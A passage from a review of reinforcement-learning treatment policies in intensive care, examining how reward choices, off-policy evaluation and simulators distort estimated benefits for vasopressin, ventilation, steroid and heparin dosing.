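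*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several members of the same team, removed the rewards for blood pressure, SOFA and lactate. It used +10 for survival and −10 for death, with a small hourly penalty for vasopressors. The penalty for vasopressin was 0.1 per hour, 1/200 of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. The model that decided whether to give vasopressin still recommended it about 80% of the time, compared with 39% for clinicians. Rewards for higher blood pressure or less norepinephrine therefore do not fully explain the frequent use of vasopressin.

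But the estimated benefit almost disappeared. By fitted Q-evaluation, the policy's average value was 0.869 and the clinicians' was 0.841, a difference of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The model's recommendations were also unstable once it could adjust norepinephrine. With the same reward and data, versions without a penalty for rare treatments recommended vasopressin 35% of the time when the model could change the norepinephrine dose by at most 0.1 µg/kg/min per step, and 97% of the time when the limit was 0.2.

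### Comparison with trials of vasopressin

Randomised trials provide a separate check on the assumption that less norepinephrine means better survival. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that the two largest, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine but found no reduction in overall mortality. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. The fall in mortality from 41% to 36% implied by OVISS is a risk ratio of about 0.88, near the most favourable end of that interval.

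These trials did not test the OVISS policy, and a drug with little average effect could still help if doctors gave it to the right patients at the right time. In VASST, 28-day mortality among patients on less than 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. For an 80 kg patient, that threshold is 0.19 µg/kg/min, close to the policy's median. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support, but they also report an interaction P value of 0.10, so the trial did not clearly show that milder cases respond differently. In VANISH, patients started treatment even earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, and overall mortality did not fall.

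Conventional analyses of patient records disagree about timing. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) compared MIMIC patients who started vasopressin when their norepinephrine dose was below 0.25 µg/kg/min with those who started when it was above. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a favourable commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, reports that mortality was lower in the low-dose group and presents OVISS as strengthening the finding. But patients who start vasopressin on a high dose of norepinephrine are usually sicker, and would probably have had a higher risk of death whenever they started it.

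Gretchen Sacha and colleagues examined 1,409 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, two of the databases OVISS used. Rimawi (2025) describes the results in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*. Patients receiving 28 µg/min of norepinephrine when they started vasopressin had nearly twice the odds of death of those receiving 9 µg/min, and each additional 1 mmol/L of lactate was associated with a 16% higher mortality risk. After adjustment for such measures of severity, the time from shock to vasopressin had no significant association with death. This agrees with the neutral OVISS result in patients who started within 12 hours. Neither analysis can separate the effect of waiting from the effect of illness that develops during the wait. The VASSPR trial addresses this problem by assigning hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min.

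## Retrospective policies for ventilation, steroids and heparin

Researchers have applied the same databases and methods to other intensive care treatments, which differ in how directly they affect the measurements in the reward. Turning up the oxygen on a ventilator raises a patient's oxygen saturation within minutes. A steroid may help restore blood pressure over several days, while heparin can prevent a dangerous clot without visibly changing a severity score.

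A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Three of its settings matter most here. Tidal volume is the size of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure left in the lungs between breaths to stop them collapsing. FiO₂ (fraction of inspired oxygen) ranges from 21%, as in room air, to 100%. Large breaths, high pressures and too much oxygen can all injure the lungs, but a patient with stiff lungs may need some of each to stay alive.

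### VentAI, a policy rewarded for survival

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) learned a policy for all three ventilator settings with a design close to the AI Clinician's. They trained the policy, VentAI, on 11,943 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III and tested it on 25,086 in eICU. They used 44 measurements, four-hour windows and up to 72 hours of data per patient. They divided each setting into seven ranges, which gave 343 possible actions. The reward was −100 if the patient died in hospital or within 90 days.

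VentAI had an estimated return of 83.3 in MIMIC-III and 84.1 in eICU, compared with 51.1 for doctors. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a gap of 32 corresponds to a 16 percentage point difference in survival before discounting. In MIMIC-III, 15.8% of patients died within 90 days, so the policy would have had to prevent nearly all of these deaths.

The figure for doctors, which comes from a learned model, also looks too low. Peine and colleagues separately put their best policy, at 93.6, about 22.6 points above the doctors' observed results. That makes the observed return about 71, close to the 68 that a mortality of 15.8% implies. The model's estimate for doctors is therefore some 20 points too low, and VentAI's advantage over the observed return is closer to 12 points than 32.

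The paper's two example patients show how optimistic the estimates can be. One was a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease, and the other was an 82-year-old man in a cardiac surgery unit with fluid around his lungs. Both died, but VentAI's estimated returns for them were +96 and +98, equivalent to survival chances of 98% and 99%, from changing only the ventilator settings.

VentAI's recommendations are more persuasive than the estimates. It chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as doctors did, and never chose more than 15 mL/kg. Solid evidence supports limiting tidal volumes to 6 mL/kg, and the MIMIC-III patients, treated between 2001 and 2012, averaged 8.3. A reward based on survival thus led the algorithm towards a practice with independent support. Peine and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have since moved towards lower volumes, so newer records would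 probably show a smaller difference.

However, VentAI also chose breaths of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg in about 2,450 of 36,225 decisions, whereas doctors chose them about 50 times. Such small breaths may suit some of the sickest patients, but they can also fail to clear enough carbon dioxide. An algorithm with so few examples has little basis for telling these cases apart, and Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of rare treatments.

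### Targets for oxygen and blood pressure

Later ventilation policies added intermediate rewards. For DeepVent, Kondrup and colleagues (2023) derived theirs from a modified version of APACHE II, a score that rates the severity of illness from vital signs, blood tests, age and chronic disease. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, used two bedside targets instead. At every step before the last, the reward is

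r = a · [1 if oxygen saturation is 94–98%, otherwise −½] + b · [1 if mean arterial pressure is 70–80 mm Hg, otherwise −½]

where a and b are fixed weights. At the end comes a fixed bonus for survival or an equal penalty for death.

The upper limit on saturation removes the incentive to give everyone as much oxygen as possible. But the reward is flat both inside and outside the range, so lowering a patient's saturation from 99% to 98% adds 1.5a, while raising it from 70% to 93% adds nothing. Similarly, a mean pressure of 65, the usual goal in septic shock, is scored as a failure, just as a pressure of 40 is.

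The policy also has more influence over oxygen saturation than over blood pressure. FiO₂ changes saturation quickly and predictably. Blood pressure depends mostly on fluids and vasopressors, which this policy does not control, although high PEEP can lower it. If a nurse starts norepinephrine and the pressure reaches 72, the policy is still rewarded for its ventilator settings. Tidal volume, the setting with the best trial evidence, has little immediate effect on saturation or blood pressure, because smaller breaths mainly prevent lung injury that appears later. The policy still chose smaller breaths and less oxygen than doctors did, but the terminal reward or the doctors' own habits are more likely than these two targets to explain the smaller breaths.

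Xu and colleagues trained medDreamer on eICU records of 21,595 patients who spent between one and 14 days on a ventilator. Their method first learns a simulator of patients from the records, then trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, and finally on simulated steps alone. They estimated hospital mortality at 12.44% under the policy and 18.27% under doctors' treatment. To get these figures, they plotted mortality against expected return for the care that patients received and read off the mortality at the policy's average return. This conversion has the same weakness as the one Wu and colleagues used.

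The results for DeepVent give a further reason to doubt the conversion from return to mortality. Xu and colleagues ran DeepVent's algorithm on the same patients as a comparison, and the conversion gave an estimated mortality of 13.80%, which implies that it would prevent about a quarter of deaths. But weighted importance sampling gave it a return of 7.71, compared with 13.31 for doctors and 9.93 for a policy that chose settings at random, and two related estimators also ranked it below both. The confidence interval around its mortality ran from 13.79% to 13.80%, too narrow to include any uncertainty about the conversion. medDreamer did best by every measure in the ventilation task, so its result is more consistent, though its estimated mortality depends on the same conversion.

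### How ventilator-free days combine death and duration

Oxygen saturation and blood pressure are poor predictors of how soon a patient will breathe without help. Long ventilation weakens the breathing muscles and can injure the lungs, so researchers have also rewarded policies for getting patients off the ventilator. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early policy by Prasad and colleagues whose reward was reduced for every additional hour on a ventilator. With this penalty alone, an early death would reduce the reward less than a slow recovery, because the penalty stops when the patient dies.

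Ventilator-free days avoid this problem. They are usually counted over 28 days. A patient who survives that period gets one point for each day off the ventilator, and a patient who dies during it gets zero. A patient who comes off the ventilator after six days and lives scores 22. One who comes off after five days and dies on day 26 scores zero, as does a survivor still on the ventilator at day 28.

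This makes the measure more sensitive than survival alone, but it also weighs deaths against days on a ventilator. If survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, one death lowers the total as much as one extra day of ventilation for each of 20 survivors. A treatment can therefore improve the average while causing more deaths. Suppose 20% of patients die under one treatment and the survivors average 20 days, so the overall average is 16.0. Under another, 24% die but the survivors average 22 days, so the overall average is 16.7. Patients who will need a ventilator for longer than 28 days score zero whether they live or die, so saving them does not raise the average.

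*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) combines ventilator-free days with physiological targets in its reward, and presents this as a more meaningful objective than mortality alone. The combined reward does give an algorithm more information, but whether it is closer to what patients want depends on how they would weigh less time on the ventilator against a higher risk of death. Researchers who use it should therefore report deaths separately.

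### VentPilot

Lee and colleagues, from Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions, published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. They designed it to learn ventilator settings from past records while accounting for intensive care doctors' preferences. The study included data from 4,296 adults, with 3,002 in the development group, 283 in Seoul for internal validation and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external validation.

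Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting to adjust for differences between patients. Seoul, where the difference was larger, had fewer patients. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, stresses that nobody had assigned these patients to care guided by VentPilot.

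These differences are very large. On the usual 28-day count, if survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, mortality would have to fall by 25 percentage points to produce a gain of 5.0 days through fewer deaths alone. If mortality were 25% and did not change, survivors would have to come off the ventilator almost a week sooner. The Mayo figure would require mortality to fall by about 15 points, or each survivor to spend four fewer days on the ventilator.

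Differences between patients could produce a gap of this size even if the advice had no effect. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have mild lung trouble and average 22 ventilator-free days, while 40 have severe trouble and average 8, whether or not their care resembles the advice. If doctors' settings resemble the advice in 70% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones, the patients with similar care average 18.9 days and the others 13.5, a difference of 5.4 days. Settings are quite likely to resemble the advice more often in mild cases, because those patients need ordinary settings, and doctors have to depart from ordinary settings when a patient is struggling.

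The weighting in the study should remove the part of such a gap that comes from recorded severity, but not the part that comes from poorly charted signs, such as a patient fighting the ventilator or tiring after an attempt to breathe alone. The external result is more valuable because it suggests that the association isn't peculiar to one hospital. But doctors at the Mayo Clinic presumably also depart from ordinary settings in difficult patients, so repeating the comparison elsewhere may reproduce the same bias.

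The second analysis, which used fitted Q-evaluation, also favoured VentPilot over the doctors. Nonalgorithmic points out that this result is in units of the study's reward and is separate from the 5.0 days. To the extent that doctors' preferences enter that reward, a higher return may partly reflect settings that doctors like. Those preferences may well keep the policy from making strange recommendations, which would be an advantage over VentAI, with its very small breaths, but doctors can also prefer the wrong setting.

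Agreement with clinicians is even less informative when a system adapts to its users. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that adapts its advice to each clinician's habits within fixed safety limits. Agreement would rise as the system learned, even if no patient did better. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the protocol for a prospective study of another ventilation system, also makes agreement with clinicians the primary endpoint, with ventilator-free days as a secondary one. Collecting data prospectively can improve the records, but the study is observational, so doctors still choose the settings for their own reasons.

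A randomised trial of a related technology gives reason for caution about gains of three to five days. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* reviews this 2025 trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop system that adjusts the ventilator to keep oxygen and carbon dioxide within target ranges. Patients who started on it early had no more ventilator-free days at day 28 than those whose clinicians followed a protocol. The count includes deaths, so the result gives no sign of a survival benefit either. The system did not learn its settings from outcomes, and VentPilot might choose better ones. But the trial tested the idea behind medDreamer's intermediate reward fairly directly, and automatic control of bedside targets did not get patients off the ventilator sooner than good conventional care.

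### Steroids, where blood pressure and survival diverge

Several studies have found that corticosteroids shorten septic shock, but their results on survival conflict. A reward based on blood pressure, vasopressor dose or SOFA would therefore probably favour giving steroids, while a reward based on survival might not.

*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) used survival of the intensive care stay as the reward. Its data were 3,051 admissions from the Dutch database AmsterdamUMCdb, divided into 28,557 days. For each day, the policy chose no steroid or one of four dose ranges, the highest being more than 300 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. On the test set of 305 admissions, the policy withheld steroids on 62% of days, compared with 52% for doctors. A statistical lower bound on the policy's expected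 reward was above the doctors' average reward.

Mortality was 22.38% where doctors' choices matched the policy and 28.33% where they did not. These percentages count days, so a patient who dies after three weeks counts far more than one who dies after two days. The breakdown by recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the totals. Bologheanu's group reports mortality with matching care as 25.85% when the policy advised no steroid and 33.02% when it advised giving one. The overall 22.38% cannot be an average of these two higher figures, so the calculations must use different bases. Within the breakdown, nearly all the apparent benefit is on days when the policy advised no steroid. When it advised giving one, mortality was nearly the same with matching care (33.02%) as without (34.27%).

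Doctors mostly gave steroids to patients in severe shock, who were more likely to die anyway. Bologheanu and colleagues expected this to bias the policy towards no treatment, and the results were consistent with this. The policy differed from doctors most in patients with septic shock, and vasopressor use had little influence on its choices, although guidelines recommend steroids mainly for patients who still need a vasopressor. One of the more influential inputs was protein in the spinal fluid, which doctors rarely measure. The researchers suggest that having a result at all indicates that doctors suspected a neurological illness. The policy may therefore have learned which patients had a different disease. That information helps to predict death but is weak evidence about whether a steroid would prevent it.

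Using survival as the reward avoids crediting steroids merely for raising blood pressure. However, as Gottesman's group found with fluids and vasopressors, it does not remove the bias towards no treatment.

### Heparin and a score that barely measures its effects

The heparin policy of Liu and colleagues uses organ failure scores both as the reward and to describe the patient. In most versions, the state consists only of the six organ scores, from SOFA or its smoothed form, cxSOFA. The simplest version uses only the SOFA total. The policy chooses among five dose ranges every four hours.

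Heparin is given mainly to prevent clots, and its main danger is bleeding. A clot or a bleed affects the reward only if it changes an organ score or kills the patient. The state also leaves out haemoglobin, clotting times and earlier doses of heparin, all of which a doctor would want to know. Two patients with the same six scores therefore get the same recommendation, even if one is still bleeding from surgery the day before.

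Few patients in the study died, so the penalty of 15 for a death had little effect on the average return. At the reported mortality of 1.83%, preventing every death would raise the average return by about 0.27, as would lowering each patient's cxSOFA by 0.27 points. The algorithm therefore learns mostly from small changes in the score, many of which have causes other than heparin.

Liu and colleagues also used the score to judge treatment. They classed a patient's recorded care as good if a large enough share of its steps met a condition on the change in score. The text describes this condition as a fall in the score, but the printed formula also counts steps on which the score stays the same, so every step could meet the condition for a patient who never improved. They wanted a measure that works when almost everyone survives, since labels based on death would then class nearly all treatment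 as good. This is a sensible reason to look beyond mortality, but cxSOFA is used in the state, the reward and the assessment, so a flaw in it can affect all three and go unnoticed.

Under the best policy, estimated mortality fell from 1.83% to 0.74% and the estimated average hospital stay from 11.11 to 9.42 days. Earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether heparin lowers 28-day mortality in sepsis at all, so a 60% relative reduction from adjusting the dose needs much stronger support. Bleeding would be the most useful additional outcome to report, because a policy could improve cxSOFA in most patients while causing serious haemorrhage in a few.

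## Experiments that change the reward

The policies for fluids, vasopressin, ventilators, steroids and heparin differ in their patients, algorithms and rewards, so comparing them does not show the effect of the reward alone. A cleaner test changes only the reward and keeps the same records and algorithm. Researchers have run such tests on hospital records and in simulators, where they can count simulated deaths.

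### One algorithm, five kinds of change

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues varied five parts of one design for fluids and vasopressors, using records of 7,956 MIMIC-III patients divided into one-hour windows. When a nurse gave a treatment partway through a window, they moved later measurements into the next window so that the state did not include the treatment's effect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, summarized each patient's history. The reward was the fall in the log-odds of death, as in Peng and colleagues. Because estimates of return are unreliable, they mainly compared how often each version recommended each dose.

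| Version | No vasopressor | No fluid | Highest fluid range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour windows | 84% | 60% | 10% |
| Baseline policy | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Baseline with other random seeds | 27–48% | 61–75% | 6–14% |
| Different recurrent network (GRU) | 23% | 61% | 8% |
| Earlier treatment left out of the state | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Four-hour windows (clinicians: 74%, 51%, 13%) | 29% | 32% | 32% |
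| Long-term reward, one setting | – | – | 40% |

The largest change came from leaving earlier treatment out of the state, after which the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step. Lu and colleagues expected a change in this direction. A patient who has already had several litres of fluid is less likely to benefit from another, and doctors are less likely to give it. If the state omits those litres, the algorithm cannot learn that further fluid helps less. All three earlier deep-learning studies of sepsis that Lu and colleagues examined had left out earlier treatment.

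Changing the random seed, which only sets the network's starting values, moved the share of decisions without a vasopressor between 27% and 48%. The resulting policies had similar estimated values, so researchers had no basis for choosing among them. An experiment that changes the reward has to produce a larger difference than this to mean much.

The long-term reward did move fluid doses well outside that range, but it is hard to say why. For patients who lived for a year, the reward was log(1 + (24 − S)/C), where S was their SOFA score at the end of the stay and C set how much the score counted. For everyone else, it was log(1 + the fraction of a year survived). Lu and colleagues intended a large C to make only survival time matter, but in the printed formula it pushes a survivor's reward towards zero, the reward for dying at once. With C at 100, the reward for a survivor whose last SOFA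 score was 4 is the same as for a patient who died on day 73, and lower than for one who died on day 200. The printed formula may contain an error. Lu and colleagues also trained these versions for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 and selected them differently, so the reward was not the only change.

In patients with a SOFA score below 5, the policies gave vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors did, while the sickest patients rarely got the highest doses. Policies trained with survival and SOFA-lactate rewards had also undertreated the sickest patients, which again suggests that the problem comes more from the records than from the reward. Lu and colleagues propose keeping only the recommendations on which many versions of the policy agree and asking experts to check those.

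### Three rewards on the same records

Luo and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They trained policies on MIMIC-III with each of three rewards: survival to discharge (±100), the SOFA-lactate formula of Raghu and colleagues, and their own NEWS2 reward. Tan and colleagues have since made a similar comparison that includes a reward learned from discharge notes.

Luo's group compared ten policies on nine metrics in 13 groups of patients. With three rewards and five random seeds, that makes 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning:

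- DQN, a basic form of deep Q-learning.
- CQL, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for rare treatments.
- BCQ, which only considers treatments similar to those in the records.
- IQL, which tries to avoid estimating the value of treatments that doctors did not give.

To keep the comparison simple, each of the four used the last 12 hours of data and a single linear layer instead of a deep network.

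The other six were baselines, which most earlier studies had left out. One was a supervised model trained to predict what the doctor would do. The other five ignored the patient. They gave no drugs, gave the maximum dose of both, picked one of these two extremes at random, picked any of the 25 treatments with equal chance, or picked treatments at random according to their frequency in the training data. Luo and colleagues reasoned that none of these five should beat doctors, so if one does, the evaluation method is suspect.

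Four of the nine metrics were versions of weighted importance sampling, and a fifth was a doubly robust estimate. The other four measured how closely the policy matched doctors' treatment, either as an error in the dose or as an F1 score, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the plain weighted estimates for the whole test set. Higher values are better, including for the negative numbers under NEWS2.

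| Policy | Survival | SOFA-lactate | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Maximum of both drugs | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Either extreme, at random | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Random, equal chances | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Random, by frequency | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Supervised model | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
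| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Under the SOFA-lactate reward, both random policies beat all four learned ones. Under the NEWS2 reward, the random policy that chose actions by frequency ranked first, just ahead of DQN. Under the survival reward, CQL and DQN ranked highest, but both random policies beat IQL and BCQ. Both random policies beat the doctors under every reward.

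The supervised model's score shows how large the errors are. The model imitates doctors, so its value should be close to theirs, but on the survival reward it scored 25 points higher, equivalent to about 12 more survivors per 100 patients before discounting.

### Why the rankings change

Under the survival reward, a survivor with a full record of 18 windows has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.29. Four policies have exactly this value. Three of them (no drugs, the random extremes and BCQ) also match each other under each of the other two rewards. The simplest explanation is that one patient who survived without either drug carries nearly all the weight in all three estimates.

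Random choice by frequency has a value of 86.87, which is 100 × 0.99¹⁴, the return of a survivor with 15 windows. Capping the weights at 1 doesn't change this value, so one patient probably dominates the estimate again. The weights depend on the policy and the model of doctors' behaviour, but not on the reward, so the estimates of 16.43 and −3.78 also come from this patient.

This would explain how the ranking can change even among policies that ignore the reward. The two dominant patients both survived, so their survival rewards differ by only 2.6 points on a scale of 200, and only because their records differ in length. Under the SOFA-lactate reward, the second patient earned about 3.4 points from falling SOFA scores and lactate, while the first earned 0.7. That difference puts the random policy ahead of the learned ones.

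Changing the metric has an equally large effect. One version of weighted importance sampling averages the estimate over 100 random resamples of the patients. Any given patient is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and the weight then shifts to other patients. With this version, the survival value of the policy that chooses randomly by frequency drops from 86.87 to 54.6, which is below the doctors' value. The maximum-dose policy ranks second under all three rewards with the doubly robust estimate, but it has the worst value under two of them with plain weighting.

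Luo and colleagues trace these problems to two kinds of error. Importance sampling gives the most weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely under the model of doctors' behaviour, and the model is least accurate for those patients. Recalibrating it made the largest weights even larger. The doubly robust estimate also needs a model of the return, and with the survival and SOFA-lactate rewards that model was poor at predicting whether a patient would live. The error was less concentrated with NEWS2, because death lowers that reward by only 1 point and the rest of the reward changes gradually. A reward can thus be easier to evaluate because it gives little weight to death, which is not a good reason to prefer it.

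The measures of similarity to doctors do not depend on importance weights, so they give clearer evidence that the reward changes the policy. DQN's F1 score was 0.20 with the survival reward, 0.17 with SOFA-lactate and 0.06 with NEWS2. With the same three rewards, CQL's score rose from 0.24 to 0.26 to 0.33, and IQL's hardly changed. The supervised model never uses the reward, yet its score still varied between 0.31 and 0.34 across the three sets of runs, so differences of 0.03 are probably noise. DQN and CQL changed by much more than that under NEWS2. But NEWS2 made DQN's policy less similar to doctors' decisions and CQL's more similar, so knowing the reward is not enough to predict the policy.

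Luo and colleagues are more hopeful that reinforcement learning could help some groups of patients, citing those whose NEWS2 fell quickly but unsteadily. In that group, CQL had an estimated return of −1.90 under the NEWS2 reward, compared with −3.01 for the supervised model and −3.41 for doctors. The survival reward results for the same patients raise some doubt, because random choice with equal chances scored +89 and random choice by frequency scored −94, which would mean that nearly everyone died. Treatment also affects how fast NEWS2 falls, and a doctor choosing treatment does not yet know which group a patient will belong to.

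*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, tests common algorithms on four simulated treatment tasks. The algorithms performed inconsistently when the simulations included noise, missing data and variation in how patients respond to drugs. For insulin treatment in intensive care, the thesis uses naive baselines to decide which evaluation methods to trust and combines several estimates. The learned insulin policies performed about as well as clinicians, a much smaller and more believable claim than the near-elimination of deaths reported in some sepsis studies.

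### Adding blood pressure to the reward

Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, made a smaller and more controlled change. They followed the AI Clinician's design with 20,496 stays from MIMIC-III and trained one policy on survival alone, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. For a second policy, they subtracted one point for each mm Hg of mean arterial pressure below 65. A single four-hour window at 55 mm Hg therefore lowers the reward by 10 points, as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival would.

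For patients with low blood pressure, the second policy withheld fluid in 28% of decisions, up from 5.5%, and recommended vasopressor doses above 0.2 µg/kg/min in 37%, up from 21%. This shift is largely expected, because vasopressors raise blood pressure more directly than fluid does and the reward does not penalize their side effects.

Drudi and colleagues also report that the second policy was better. The lower confidence bound on its estimated value was 88.64, compared with 86.01 for the survival policy, even though the added penalty can only reduce a return. They attribute this to earlier feedback on which individual actions helped.

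Faster feedback cannot be the reason, because the algorithm works from a complete table of transition probabilities and can calculate the best policy exactly, however late the reward comes. Within that table, no policy earns more for survival than the one trained on survival. If the policy trained with the blood-pressure term does better in test patients, either the table is inaccurate or the estimate is noisy. The estimate comes from weighted importance sampling, and the 2.6-point gap is about the same as the gap between the two dominant patients in Luo's data. The study is good evidence that a blood-pressure term changes treatment, but it gives little reason to think that patients would benefit.

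### Using severity scores only to rule treatments out

Researchers can also use severity scores without adding them to the final reward. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Ali Shirali and colleagues suggest that a score too crude to identify the best treatment may still identify bad ones. Their algorithm first learns a separate Q value for survival and for each of the four rewards based on changes in SOFA and lactate. It then draws many random sets of weights for combining the five Q values, picks a treatment under each set, and discards the treatments it never picks. Finally, it learns again with survival as the only reward, choosing among the remaining treatments.

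They tested this on 20,912 MIMIC-III stays. The doctors' return was 51.9. Ordinary conservative Q-learning, trained on survival, reached at most 35, compared with 84.5 for the AI Clinician on much the same data.

| Strictness of pruning | Treatments left out of 25 | Doctor's choice still available | Estimated value (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 19.7 | 95% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83% | 41 ± 15 |
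| Strict | 4.1 | 49% | 66 ± 19 |

Only the strictest version of pruning scored above the doctors, by less than one standard error, and it ruled out what the doctor did in half of all cases. Pruning seems to help compared with the same algorithm without it. Part of the gain may come from closer agreement with doctors, which rose with stricter pruning. Shirali's group acknowledges that importance sampling tends to favour policies that agree with doctors.

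The pruning mostly removed extreme doses and combinations that the researchers call incoherent, such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor. That combination may be right for a patient whose lungs are already full of fluid, but the second stage can't restore a treatment that the first has removed. The treatment that is best for survival should in principle remain, because one possible set of weights puts everything on survival, but the random draws put more weight on the other four rewards. Because norepinephrine adds points to the SOFA score, a filter built on SOFA may also discourage its use, even though the final reward counts only survival.

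### Testing rewards in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can let a policy treat as many patients as they like and see who survives. Shirali's group did this with a simple model of sepsis in which a policy turns antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator on or off. Patients are discharged when their vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and they die when three or more vital signs are abnormal. The main reward was +100 for discharge and −100 for death. The researchers hid this reward in 90% of training episodes to imitate gaps in real records.

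They then added rewards for good vital signs. Ordinary Q-learning had a return of about 2 when these rewards had a weight of 0.1, but the return fell to −8 at a weight of 1, which was worse than with no added reward. If the return counts only discharge and death, and every episode ends in one or the other, that fall means 5 more patients in 100 died. The pruned version stayed stable across weights. In this case, rewarding better measurements led to worse outcomes, and the researchers could see this because they knew the outcomes. However, the simulated patients were very simple, so the size of the effect can't be applied to real patients.

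Other simulators use hospital records to learn how patients respond to treatment. Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Sepsis World Model*, trained neural networks on MIMIC to predict a patient's next state, when the stay would end, and whether the patient would live. They then used Q-learning to train treatment policies on the simulated patients under three rewards. When the reward was ±15 for the outcome alone, the policy gave nearly everyone the same treatment, and stays became implausibly short. When it was ±1,000 for the outcome with a penalty for high doses, the treatments were milder but in some versions even less varied. The SOFA-lactate formula produced a more realistic mix of treatments, though stays were still very short.

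Kiani and colleagues suspected that their simulator had learned too much from a few treatments that happened to end well. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021), which reviews the simulator under the name GYMIC, explains that some treatments occurred only a few times in the data and every patient who got them recovered. In the simulator, these treatments became "silver bullets" that guarantee a cure, although in reality they may be dangerous.

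Such accidents are common in small samples. If a treatment has no effect and 80% of patients survive, three patients who receive it will all survive about half the time. With hundreds of patient states and 25 treatments, many rare combinations will have no deaths by luck, and an algorithm that searches for the highest return will find them. The SOFA-lactate reward made the policy look more sensible, but it didn't remove these false cures from the simulator.

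*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which introduced the simulator that Gross studied, dealt with this by removing rare treatments. The simulator has 716 patient states, and a treatment is permitted in a state only if it occurred there more than 20 times, whereas the AI Clinician's threshold was 5. If the survival rate is 80%, five patients in a row will all survive by chance 33% of the time, but 20 will only 1% of the time. When a policy picks a treatment below the threshold, the simulator applies the average effect of the permitted ones, so the policy gains nothing from picking it.

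Choudhary and colleagues set the reward to 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so the expected return is the probability of survival. They dropped the AI Clinician's discount of 0.99 because it also rewards speed. Random treatment gives 78% survival, and the best possible policy gives 88%.

The AI Clinician's estimated value implied that almost nobody would die. In a stricter model of similar patients with a similar reward, 12% die even under the best possible policy. The resulting 88% survival rate is probably still too high, because the best policy is by definition the one that benefits most from errors in the table. It beats random treatment by only 10 percentage points, partly because the simulator limits random choices to treatments that doctors often gave in that state. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the simulator to guide medical practice.

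In *MedGym*, Wang and colleagues address the lack of data by combining a neural network with equations that describe roughly how oxygen, lactate and other measurements affect one another, and by keeping doses within fixed limits. They also report SOFA and safety separately, with safety measured as the share of time that lactate stays below 4 mmol/L. In 70 simulated patients, average SOFA was slightly lower under policies that could choose when to intervene than under policies on a fixed schedule. But when the researchers trained policies on groups of similar patients, lactate stayed in the safe range 88% of the time under the flexible schedule and 91% under the fixed one. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, but a single combined reward would have hidden that the flexible schedule did better on one measure and worse on the other.

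The equations also rest on assumptions. One is that vasopressors raise lactate by reducing blood flow to the tissues. That can happen at high doses, but in a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low, a vasopressor may improve blood flow and lower lactate. The network can correct the equations where it has data, but each patient's model is built from that patient's record alone, so it contains no examples of how the patient would have responded to different treatment. Liventsev and colleagues warn about simulators whose designers build in their own view of good care. A policy that does well in such a simulator may only have learned that view.

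### What a simulator built from records leaves out

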